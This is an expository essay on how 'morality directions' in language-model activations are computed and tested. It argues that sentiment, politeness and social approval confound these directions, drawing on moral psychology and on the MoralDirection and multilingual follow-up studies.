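# Sentiment, politeness and social approval as confounds of morality directions in language models

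## What is a morality direction, and how can another property hide in it?

A morality direction is a vector in a language model's internal space along which morally good and morally bad text differ. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes the next word from them. Researchers find that these numbers differ systematically between descriptions of good and bad conduct. They condense the difference into a single vector and label it "morality" or "ethics". They can then use the vector to rate new text, steer a model's output in either direction, or set a training target.

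Researchers choose the label "morality direction", and it may be wrong. In ordinary writing, good deeds tend to appear with pleasant words, good manners and other people's approval. A vector computed from morally good and bad texts could track any of these properties instead of moral goodness, or along with it. Statisticians call such a property a confound. The easiest one to reason about is valence, which is how positive or negative something is, for whatever reason. A text's sentiment is the valence it expresses.

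### From a sentence to an activation

A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises each token's list based on the tokens before it. A token's list after a given layer is called an activation, or hidden state. It usually has several thousand entries, so we can picture it as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. The sentences "Maria found a wallet and returned it to its owner" and "Maria found a wallet and kept the money" have final activations at different points in this space.

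Researchers have to choose which token's activation to read. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the last token of a text; *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses the average over all tokens. The last token is a sensible choice because attention heads, which are components of the model, copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, traced this copying in the small model GPT-2, on film reviews of the form "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Nine heads do most of the copying. Some write the sentiment of "incredible" and "enjoyed" onto the later, neutral word "movie", and others read it from there to produce the verdict. So the activation at a neutral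 word, or even at a comma, can contain the tone of everything before it, and anyone who looks for morality at the end of the wallet sentences will find tone there as well.

The search for directions relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a property of text corresponds to a direction in activation space and the strength of the property to the distance along it. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some properties work this way, from a strong version, in which nearly all do, and judges the strong version almost certainly false. A morality direction requires only the weak version, but it is an empirical question whether moral goodness is one of the properties that work this way.

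### Three ways to compute a direction

For simplicity, suppose a layer held only two numbers per token. The sentence about returning the wallet gives (5, 2), and the one about keeping the money gives (1, −1). Subtracting the second point from the first gives (4, 3), an arrow from the bad sentence to the good one. Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6).

With a whole contrast set (a group of good texts and a group of bad ones), researchers average the activations within each group and subtract one average from the other. This method, called the difference of means, is the most common one for steering and needs no training. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses it in 14 models, at a quarter, a half and three quarters of each model's depth, subtracting the mean activation of unacceptable versions of a sentence from that of acceptable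 versions.

A linear probe is a simple classifier. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, and training adjusts the weights until the sum is high for one group and low for the other. The list of weights, scaled to length one, is the direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* uses linear probes to separate moral sentences from matched neutral ones, with one probe for each of six kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty) at each of 16 layers, which gives 96 directions per model.

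The difference of means points from the centre of one group to the centre of the other and does not depend on how widely the texts scatter around each centre. A probe takes this scatter into account by giving little weight to coordinates on which texts of the same group already differ a lot, since these do little to separate the groups. In the closed form that Sadeghi and Becker use, the probe direction is the difference of means multiplied by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix, a table of how the coordinates vary together inside each group. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call the difference of means a pattern, the way activations move when a property changes, and the probe a filter, the direction along which the property can be detected most reliably. Pattern and filter coincide only if activations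 scatter equally in all directions.

The third recipe, principal component analysis, uses no labels in its central step. It finds the first principal component, the direction along which a cloud of points varies most. Patrick Schramowski's group found the first published morality direction this way (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*). *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a variant that starts from the differences within pairs, subtracts their average, and takes the first principal component of the remainder. The method does not determine which end of the line is "good", so researchers choose the sign afterwards by majority vote over labelled examples. If every good sentence differed from its bad partner by exactly the same vector, subtracting the average would delete that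 vector and leave only incidental variation. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares the recipes on this idealised case and finds that the difference of means recovers the common shift, while the alternatives often miss its direction or length.

Different methods of finding a direction give nearly the same result on simple texts. Tigges and colleagues compared their sentiment directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the first layer of GPT-2, the difference of means had a cosine of 0.991 with the probe and 0.946 with the principal component. This agreement suggests that the directions were computed correctly, but it is weak evidence that they represent sentiment, because all the methods used the same texts and any confound in those texts would affect them all.

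### Reading, steering and ablation

To score a text, we project its activation onto the direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The wallet sentences score 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 and 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2. A higher score means more of whatever the direction tracks.

Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether the output changes. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a direction by subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love". Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Turner and colleagues chose the words to differ in sentiment, but someone who saw only the output might just as well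 have named the direction "kindness".

Ablation removes a direction from the model's computation to test what the model loses without it. When Tigges and colleagues ablated their sentiment direction, a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative lost 76 percent of its accuracy above chance. Activation patching is a more precise test. Researchers run the model on "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the classification flips. Patching along a single sentiment direction at a single layer flipped the classification for 53.5 percent of real review phrases.

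Researchers find sparse autoencoder features by training a second network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, without telling it which properties to look for. They then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and the names can be wrong. *The Story So Far*, an overview of these techniques for lay readers, gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

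A direction that succeeds at one of these operations won't necessarily succeed at another. Sadeghi and Becker computed a graded series of directions between the probe and the difference of means, for truthfulness and for sentiment in three models, to find which read best and which steered best. In all six cases, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the one that read best. Steering is also less reliable than single examples suggest. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered one Llama 2 model toward 36 behaviours and found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of test questions. When they changed only the format of the prompts used to compute a vector, the cosine between the old and new vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

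Projection, steering and ablation can show that a direction separates the texts and that the model's output depends on it, but they don't identify the property by which it separates them.

### The arithmetic of a mixed direction

Suppose the first number in the two-number layer encodes moral goodness and the second encodes valence. Returning the wallet is 4 units better than keeping the money and 3 units more pleasant, since one story ends with a relieved owner and the other with a loss. Scaled to length 1, this difference gives the direction (0.8, 0.6), which a researcher would label "morality" even though it mixes goodness and valence.

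The general case works the same way. Write an activation as moral goodness times a moral vector *m*, plus valence times a valence vector *v*, plus everything else, much as Fel and colleagues write theirs as an intended concept, an unwanted concept and noise. If the good texts exceed the bad ones on average by an amount *a* in goodness and *b* in valence, and agree on average in everything else, then subtraction cancels what they share and leaves

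difference of means = *a*·*m* + *b*·*v*.

The difference of means isolates the moral vector only if *b* is zero. Fel and colleagues likewise say that the difference of means estimates a concept's direction when other factors are controlled. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that length, topic and writing style can also affect the difference, even in datasets that someone has tried to balance.

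The valence vector affects what a model writes. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a model along directions taken from emotion probes, and three people rated the emotional tone of the output. No rater put any text from the negative condition above 3 on the valence scale, or any text from the positive condition below 3. Models have strong, usable directions for pleasantness, and the good and bad deeds in a contrast set can easily differ in pleasantness too.

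A direction that mixes moral goodness with valence can still track goodness closely. Suppose it scores text as 0.8 times moral goodness plus 0.6 times valence, where both are scaled to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and the two correlate at 0.8 in ordinary text. The covariance of the score with goodness is 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. The variance of the score is 0.64 + 0.36 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.768, so its standard deviation is about 1.33. Dividing 1.28 by 1.33 gives a correlation of about 0.96 between the score and moral goodness, which is very high by the usual standards of measurement.

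In a crossed case, a text's goodness and valence have opposite signs. Suppose an electrician shouts at an apprentice, "Get your hand off that cable, you fool, it will kill you." The warning is needed but harsh, so we assign it a moral goodness of +1 and a valence of −2. It scores 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. Now suppose a car dealer who knows that the brakes are failing warmly tells a nervous buyer that she has nothing to worry about. We assign this lie a goodness of −1 and a valence of +2. It scores +0.4, so the direction ranks it above the warning.

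| Weight on goodness | Weight on valence | Correlation with goodness in ordinary text | Score of the harsh warning | Score of the soothing lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.96 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.95 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | −2.0 | +2.0 |

The direction in the bottom row has no moral content, yet it still correlates with goodness at 0.80. If both properties follow a bell curve, it would sort about 80 percent of ordinary texts correctly into good and bad, and the 0.8/0.6 blend would sort about 91 percent. Texts at least as good and at least as unpleasant as the electrician's warning would make up roughly one in 20 million, so a benchmark drawn from ordinary text would hardly ever contain one. High accuracy on such a benchmark therefore does not show that a direction has moral content.

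The blend arises even when someone labels ordinary texts as good or bad with perfect moral judgment. Because goodness and valence correlate at 0.8, the two groups of texts will differ in valence by 0.8 times as much as they differ in goodness. Scaled to length one, the difference of means has components of 0.78 for goodness and 0.62 for valence, which nearly matches the blend in the example. The first principal component does slightly worse, because it would weight goodness and valence equally if nothing else varied, as in the third row of the table.

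How much valence a probe picks up is harder to predict. A probe can do better than the other recipes because training can use the minority of texts in which the two properties diverge to cancel out valence. If the layer encodes goodness without noise, the best linear probe in this example gives valence a weight of exactly zero. But if the model encodes goodness faintly, the clearer valence signal becomes useful evidence of goodness, and the best probe gives it some weight. Random noise with 45 percent of the variance of the moral signal is enough to make the best probe weight the two equally. This is how a direction can predict a concept well by exploiting variation correlated with it, as Sadeghi and Becker remark. Whether a probe picks up less valence than a difference of means therefore depends on how strongly the model encodes morality, which is usually what the researcher wants to find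 out.

If goodness and valence always vary together in the data, no method can separate them. Fel and colleagues created an extreme case of this with images. They trained a classifier on 2,066 photographs in which every waterbird appeared in front of water and every landbird in front of land. On its worst combination of bird and background, the classifier was right 51.6 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing.

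*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a real case in language models. It examines vectors that should have captured logical reasoning, computed by contrasting a model's successes and failures at judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On the contradictions, success almost always meant answering "contradiction" and failure meant answering "entailment", so the vector captured a preference for one answer over the other. A version computed with principal component analysis had the same flaw, and steering with it cut the model's accuracy on true entailments to 44.2 percent. A simple check exposed the error because the correct answers to entailment questions are not in dispute. A similar check for morality requires someone to build the crossed cases and defend their moral labels.

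The worked example also assumes that *m* and *v* are at right angles. If the angle between them is smaller, even a perfectly recovered moral vector scores pleasant text as somewhat more moral, and steering along either vector shifts both properties. Braun suspects that some of this overlap is inherent in the concepts, as with toxicity and negative sentiment, and cites a finding that steering a model toward positive sentiment made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

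### Aiming an objective at an internal concept

A correlation of 0.96 is high enough for some purposes, such as roughly mapping which topics a model treats as moral, where a few misplaced warnings are tolerable. A more ambitious idea from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is much more demanding. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes finding an AI system's internal concept of human values, or of another target such as what the user intends, and pointing the system's search for plans directly at that concept. This assumes that the system has such a concept and a search process that can be redirected. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* expresses a similar hope about corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction from people.

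The idea attracts people because nobody would have to write down what goodness is. The vector contains almost no description of it. A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low Dimensional Bottleneck* compares the vector with a direction for "elephant". A model may have just one such direction, but an alien would learn nothing about elephants from a thought's position along it. That position is informative only inside a model that already has the concept, and the vector serves as a pointer to that understanding.

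Critics have questioned whether models have a definite concept of goodness to find. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that systems learn concepts only as precisely as their training required, so the right concept might exist but be very fuzzy. *How Human Like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be* is more optimistic, arguing that AI systems will plausibly have concepts such as honesty early in training, but it grants that a system can have a concept without being motivated by it. Confounding is a separate obstacle. Even if a model's concept of goodness were sharp and its search easy to redirect, the vector that researchers find would still have to represent that concept. An objective based on the 0.8/0.6 blend would rank the dealer's lie above the electrician's warning, and a system that searches for high scores could produce such texts far more often than they occur in ordinary writing.

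## When are pleasant tone, good manners or approval a confound, and when are they part of morality?

An objective that ranks the dealer's lie above the electrician's warning is mistaken only if a warm tone doesn't make a lie morally better. Few people would defend the dealer, but the general claim that such properties are separate from morality is more contentious. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that manners, custom or approval are part of morality. If they are right, a direction that tracks one of these properties may be less of a mistake than it looks.

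### Four properties that accompany goodness

An event and the wording that describes it each have a valence, meaning how positive or negative they are. The two can differ, as when a police report describes a murder in neutral words.

Politeness means conforming to manners in wording or conduct. Linguists often explain it through face, the social standing that a person claims and expects others to respect. In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory, positive politeness serves a person's wish to be liked, and negative politeness the wish for autonomy. Both use markers that researchers can count, such as thanks, apologies, hedges and indirect requests. In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) counted 32 kinds of politeness marker in conversations between people and ChatGPT, and used separate tools to score the same messages for moral values and sentiment.

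Conventionality is conformity to what is usual or expected in a group. A conventional act can be wrong, as when an official takes bribes in an office where everyone does. Social desirability is the degree to which an answer or act earns other people's approval, so it depends on who is watching. It often coincides with conventionality, but most people admire giving a kidney to a stranger even though it is highly unusual.

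Each of these properties can come apart from moral goodness.

| Case | Moral judgment | What could mislead a direction |
|---|---|---|
| A swindler thanks a widow graciously as she signs over her savings | Wrong | Politeness and pleasant tone |
| A swimmer curses at a drowning man while dragging him ashore | Right | Rudeness and harsh tone |
| A nurse reports her popular colleagues for hiding dosing errors, and they shun her | Right | Low social desirability on her ward |
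| A surgeon amputates a climber's infected foot, with her consent, to save her life | Right | Negative valence |
| A student wears pyjamas to a lecture | Neither | Low conventionality |
| A landslide buries a village | Neither, since nobody did anything | Strongly negative valence |

The last two cases reveal an error that the others do not. On the direction that weights goodness by 0.8 and valence by 0.6, a theft that the owner never notices (goodness −1, valence 0) scores −0.8. The landslide (goodness 0, valence −2) scores −1.2. The direction therefore ranks a natural disaster as morally worse than a theft.

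### Verdicts that stay fixed

The argument for calling tone, manners and approval confounds is that they can change without changing the moral verdict on an act. A polite swindler who tricks a widow out of her savings would still be stealing if he were surly. A bad-tempered swimmer who saves someone's life would have saved the same life if he had kept his temper. If pyjamas became normal dress at lectures, nobody could complain about a student who wore them, but no change of custom would make the swindle fair. A vector that represents morality should therefore keep these cases in the same order when only tone or custom changes.

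In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing the premise that people's moral verdicts stay fixed when the rules or the setting change. He and his colleagues described small misdeeds to children, such as pushing someone off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school. They asked whether the act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong at another school or in another country. They also asked the children to explain their answers.

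Most children tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention by their fourth birthday, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. They typically judge hitting and stealing wrong everywhere, even with permission, citing the harm. Breaches of convention seem wrong to them only where a rule forbids them, and they explain this by the rule, what people expect or the threat of punishment. Psychologists have found the same pattern in adults, in several countries and religions, and in autistic children.

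According to Turiel, moral rules concern harm, justice and rights, while conventions coordinate a group's behaviour and could have been different. *Representations of moral violations* explains that, on this view, permission cannot cancel a moral wrong because an act such as an unprovoked punch in the face does harm in any culture.

Researchers in this tradition also find that people rate moral breaches as more serious than conventional ones. Seriousness is a weaker mark of morality than generality or independence from authority. Kelly and Stich (2008), in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, point out that Judith Smetana, one of Turiel's collaborators, does not accept seriousness as a formal criterion. Choosing texts for a contrast set by seriousness also risks reintroducing valence as a confound, because serious wrongs tend to be unpleasant to read about.

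Turiel's questions separate moral judgments from other kinds, such as judgments of etiquette, but not correct moral judgments from mistaken ones. Some writers in this tradition confuse the two distinctions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The label "morality direction" is similarly ambiguous. The probes in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* separate moral sentences from neutral ones, while a difference of means between good and bad deeds is supposed to separate right from wrong. A sentence about fraud should score high on the probes and low on the difference of means.

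### One capacity or two?

Other researchers doubt that people judge moral and conventional matters with separate parts of the mind. Kelly and Stich describe the disagreement as one between two possible designs of the mind. In the design they reconstruct from the work of Turiel's school, the mind keeps rules about harm, justice and rights in one store and all other rules in another. Each store also holds information about its rules, such as whether an authority can suspend them.

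*A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012) proposes the rival design, in which one mechanism picks up whatever norms prevail around a child. A second mechanism stores them in a single database and motivates people to obey them and to punish those who don't. The database can hold rules about food, burial and deference as well as rules about violence. This design predicts that people will treat every rule in the database as independent of authority, even rules about food, but that the rules will vary in how serious they are and whom they cover. A design with two databases predicts instead that independence from authority, generality and harm will occur together.

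The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt also leaves the border of morality blurred in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He argues that moral judgments come from quick intuitions and that the reasons usually come afterwards. He defines moral judgments as evaluations of a person's acts or character by virtues that a culture treats as obligatory. He deliberately leaves room for marginal cases, such as the low opinion that some health-conscious groups have of people who eat cheeseburgers.

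If Turiel is right, people should not moralise acts they consider harmless. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tested this on 360 adults and children of higher and lower social status in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities. Their stories described private, offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Students at elite universities saw these acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, moralised them, and their emotional reactions predicted their verdicts better than their views about harm did. But unlike Turiel's test, this one included a question about punishment and none about authority. Turiel's school rejects punishment as a criterion because people punish breaches of convention too.

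The main challenge to Turiel's evidence concerns harmful acts that people excuse. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) noticed that earlier studies had used only schoolyard harms, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They tested a wider range of cases on 1,635 people online. Each person judged one pair of scenarios. In six of the nine sets, the act was the same, but an authority forbade it in one scenario and allowed it in the other.

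| Harmful act | Share who said it was OK when forbidden | Share who said it was OK when not forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing military trainees in a mock interrogation | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Whipping | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing prisoners | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |

Participants were also more likely to accept harmful acts set further in the past. Many accepted the whipping of a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004, and 11 percent accepted slavery in ancient Greece and Rome, while 7 percent accepted it in the American South.

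Permission clearly changed many people's verdicts. It is less clear whether it changed their view of the harm itself, because the forbidden versions add a second fault. The sergeant who abuses trainees also disobeys orders, and the teacher also breaks the law. In four of the six scenarios, a majority rejected the act even when nobody had forbidden it. The order of the two versions also affected the answers in most scenarios, and Kelly and colleagues were unsure how to interpret this. Critics attacked the study's argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open. There is more agreement on simple cases, since the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development* reports that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, though they differ over force that an authority orders.

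If people judge all kinds of conduct with one capacity, their writing may reflect this, and a model that learns from it could well have a single direction for breaches of any norm. That direction would be real, but "morality" would be too narrow a name for it. It would also be a poor measure of moral goodness, because even people who judge all conduct with one capacity can consider fraud far worse than wearing pyjamas in the wrong place. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* takes no side on whether people have one such capacity, and keeps moral pairs and etiquette pairs separate.

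### Can rudeness, disapproval or custom make an act wrong?

Rudeness can itself wrong someone, as when a doctor hurts a frightened patient by sneering at her. Experiments on table manners suggest that people notice such harms. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that people tended to condemn a dinner guest for spitting in his water glass before drinking from it, even if the hosts allowed it, and he attributed this to disgust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether the act had affected anyone badly. In their study, 71 percent of participants said it had affected the other guests, and these people were more likely to condemn it despite the hosts' permission. Turiel likewise accepted that wearing a bikini to a funeral is more than a breach of custom, since it can distress the mourners.

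Politeness sometimes contributes to moral goodness, so requiring a moral direction to ignore it completely is too strict. Its contribution is limited, though. Judges may think a little less of the swimmer for cursing, but they will not think him worse than the swindler. A moral direction should shift about as much as the judges' judgments do when an insult hurts someone, and hardly at all when a gruff tone bothers nobody.

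Sentimentalism gives a deeper reason to doubt that approval is a confound. David Hume and other 18th-century British philosophers, whose tradition Haidt draws on, held that people have a moral sense that produces a pleasant feeling of approval toward kind acts and a feeling of disapproval toward vice. If moral judgment consists in approval, a direction that tracks approval seems to track morality, and researchers could not vary one while holding the other fixed.

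But the judge's approval is different from the approval of the people in the story. A sentimentalist who judges that the nurse did right feels approval of her, even if her colleagues' anger makes her act socially undesirable on the ward. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume also counts a feeling as moral only if it comes from considering a character in general, without reference to one's own interest, and colleagues who fear for their jobs do not meet that condition. Someone can also approve of the amputation and find the description horrible. Sentimentalists can therefore put the crossed cases in the usual order. They do have grounds to reject the stricter demand that a moral direction be orthogonal to valence, because if approval is a positive feeling, they would expect some overlap between the two.

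Relativists hold that a group's norms determine what is right for that group, so breaking a custom may be morally wrong. Richard Shweder and colleagues found apparent examples in Bhubaneswar, a temple town in India. Residents judged it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week, while Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel and colleagues answered that the residents saw a harm that the Americans did not. The residents believed that fish would arouse the widow's sexual appetite and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. On this reading, the two groups disagree about the facts and may share a moral principle.

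Most of the crossed cases remain usable even if the relativist is right, but each has to say where it happens so that a relativist knows whose norms apply. Almost no group would have a norm that permits fraud when the swindler is polite, and the nurse's colleagues may be breaking their own profession's rules by hiding the errors. Convention is harder to separate from morality. Many groups distinguish their dress codes from their rules against theft, but Shweder and colleagues found hardly any rules in Bhubaneswar that residents treated as mere convention. A harmless breach of custom is therefore a usable test case only if the group in question regards it as harmless.

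### What a test can assume

A researcher can test a direction without settling why acts are right or wrong. Turiel, Haidt, a sentimentalist and a relativist would explain differently why the nurse did right and the swindler did wrong, but all of them can accept that careful judges say so. Careful judges are people who know the relevant facts, take their time and have no stake in the outcome. A direction labelled "moral" has to rank crossed cases, where tone or approval conflicts with morality, as these judges do.

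These disputes affect how to collect the judgments. Given Royzman's result, researchers should not assume that a breach of manners is harmless, so they should ask the judges in each case whether anyone was hurt. The judges should also rate pleasantness, politeness, conventionality and likely approval separately from rightness, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a case separates rightness from them. If the judges disagree about a case, as they probably would about the permitted abuse of trainees, the way a direction ranks it cannot count against that direction. A result also holds only for the population the judges came from, since people in Bhubaneswar consider it a grave wrong for a widow to eat fish, while people in Chicago see nothing wrong with it.

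A direction must pass such a test to be called a morality direction, but passing does not guarantee that it tracks moral truth. It fails under all of these theories if it ranks the swindler above the nurse, but even if it ranks them correctly, it may still reproduce its judges' errors. For example, a direction fitted to the opinions of 18th-century ships' officers would reproduce their errors about whipping.

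## How do tone, manners and approval get into a direction?

A direction fitted to people's opinions picks up both their errors and whatever else accompanied right and wrong in the underlying texts. This can happen when the model learns from ordinary writing, when researchers choose the texts to contrast, and when annotators label those texts.

### What a model learns from ordinary text

Language models learn by predicting words, so they represent words similarly if those words appear in similar contexts. After "Maria returned the wallet, and its owner", a likely continuation is "thanked her", whereas after "Maria kept the money, and its owner", "called the police" is more likely. To predict these continuations well, a model needs some estimate, by the end of the first clause, of how people will react, even if the text never mentions a reaction. Words of praise add to the overlap between moral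 and other judgments, because English speakers call deeds, meals and sentences "good".

Schramowski and colleagues recorded an example of this mixing in BERT, a model that Google trained to fill in gaps in books and Wikipedia articles. They gave it sentences such as "Greeting my guests is a ... behaviour" and noted the most probable words for the gap. These included "normal" and "polite" for greeting guests, "desirable" and "good" for having savings, "healthy" and "natural" for eating, and "criminal" and "risky" for stealing money. The top choice for most neutral and positive actions was "common", which the researchers left out of their main table as too general. BERT filled the same gap with words for manners, prudence, health, law and custom.

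A word can also be rated as bad because of the contexts it appears in. In *The Moral Choice Machine*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) used word vectors learned from Google News to rank about 20,000 verbs by how closely they resembled pleasant or unpleasant words. "Exculpate", which means to clear someone of blame, was among the 50 worst. They note that exculpating someone isn't bad behaviour, but the word is closely related to wrongdoing in meaning and context.

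### The first moral direction, step by step

That ranking supplied many of the verbs for MoralDirection, the first published morality direction, which the same group posted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022. The ranking used word lists from the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair a concept with pleasant or unpleasant words. The pleasant list includes "honest" and "loyal", but also "rainbow", "diamond" and "vacation". The unpleasant list includes "murder", but also "cancer", "vomit" and "poverty". A verb's score is its average cosine similarity to the pleasant words minus its average cosine similarity to the unpleasant ones. The 50 highest-scoring verbs, which the group called Do's, include "brunch", "picnic" and "snuggle". The 50 lowest, the Don'ts, include "torture" and "slander", but also "rot" and "miscount".

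The group checked these lists against AFINN, a lexicon that rates the sentiment of words from −5 to 5. The Do's that appear in the lexicon average 2.34 and the Don'ts −2.37. *The Moral Choice Machine* presents this as confirmation that the verbs were in the right lists. But AFINN measures sentiment, so these averages mainly show that the lists differ strongly in sentiment.

For MoralDirection, the group used 64 verbs, with 24 positive, 24 negative and 16 others, such as "eat", "travel" and "talk". Of the 48 positive and negative verbs, 28 appear among the earlier Do's and Don'ts. Many of the negative verbs name serious wrongs, such as murder, rape and torture. Most of the positive ones name pleasures, such as relaxing and cuddling, or courtesies, such as greeting, thanking and complimenting. Only a few name conduct that people would ordinarily praise as morally good, such as volunteering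 and comforting.

Schramowski and colleagues put each of the 64 verbs into ten questions, including "Should I ...?", "Is it allowed to ...?" and "Is it polite to ...?". They turned each question into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained further to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. They averaged the ten vectors for each verb, took the first principal component of the 64 averages, and called it the moral direction.

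The choice of verbs probably matters more than the question about politeness in bringing manners into the direction. Principal component analysis starts by subtracting the average of all the points, so it would remove any vector that a question's wording added equally to every verb. The wording can affect the direction only by shifting some verbs differently from others. The verbs determine where the points lie, and because one group names courtesies and pleasures and another names crimes, the line of greatest variation will tend to run from one group to the other, much as a difference of means would. On the resulting direction, "congratulate", "compliment", "welcome" and "smile" scored highest, and "kill" and "murder" were among the lowest.

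### What the correlation with human answers shows

The first component accounted for 25.64 percent of the variance in the verb vectors. As a test, 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 people online answered yes or no to questions such as "Should I steal money?". Scores on the first component correlated with the share of yes answers at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online group. The correlations for the second and third components were close to zero, so the first component contains most of what the method can predict about these answers.

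Individual scores are less reassuring. In this selection from the published results, 1 is the most positive score and −1 the most negative.

| Action | MoralDirection | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my guests | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Having fun | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
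| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

The direction places killing time above helping old people, and eating meat almost level with theft. Both groups of participants disagreed with the first ranking and rated eating meat and theft far apart.

The participants' answers also reflect more than morality. They approved of having fun about as strongly as of helping old people, presumably because "Should I have fun?" is a question about what is advisable. A direction that mixed morality with pleasantness and prudence could therefore match these answers better than a purely moral one.

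To test whether its choice of verbs mattered, the group repeated the procedure with three sets of 64 verbs drawn at random from the 1,000 most common English verbs. Two of the resulting directions correlated with the human answers, at 0.64 and 0.60, but the third did not (−0.01). So an evaluative axis often emerges from ordinary verbs, and the hand-picked list made it more prominent. The group also tried a fresh set of Do's and Don'ts, which produced a direction whose scores correlated with the original scores at 0.92. But the fresh verbs came from the group's own earlier lists, so the Do's and Don'ts probably differed in pleasantness too. Neither test varied sentiment while holding morality fixed.

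Schramowski and colleagues used "moral" in a descriptive sense, for the norms that a society expects people to follow, and warned against using their direction's scores as advice. On that definition, custom and approval belong in the direction. *The Moral Choice Machine*, which used the same ten questions, describes their yes and no answers as "two extremes of social desirability". Including pleasantness is harder to defend on any definition, since a society can value fun without making it a norm.

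The direction's most successful application also concerned manners at least as much as morals. Schramowski and colleagues used it to filter the output of GPT-2, removing candidate words that gave the text a negative score. They measured toxicity with a commercial tool that defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. On prompts that were already toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 71 to 31 percent. A direction with compliments at one end would probably filter out insults whether or not it could recognise a politely worded fraud.

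### Five languages and a word-by-word reading

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl and colleagues (2022) repeated the method in Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese. They machine-translated the verbs and questions and compared the scores with the answers from the earlier study. In XLM-R, a multilingual model, the correlations ranged from 0.74 for Czech to 0.86 for English and Chinese.

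These figures depended on first training the model to represent whole sentences. When Hämmerl and colleagues instead averaged the vectors of individual tokens, the English correlation was −0.30 for XLM-R and −0.13 for an English-only BERT. What MoralDirection measures may therefore come partly from pretraining and partly from the sentence training, which teaches a model to recognize when one sentence follows from another or contradicts it.

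They then scored film subtitles in two languages at a time and inspected the 500 sentence pairs whose scores differed most in each comparison. Because these were the worst cases, they show what kinds of error occur but not how often. Many scores seemed to depend on single words. XLM-R gave "Traitors ... like you!" a score of 0.72, possibly because "like you" usually expresses affection. It gave the German for "pure poison" 0.65, probably because the German word for poison, "Gift", looks like the English word "gift".

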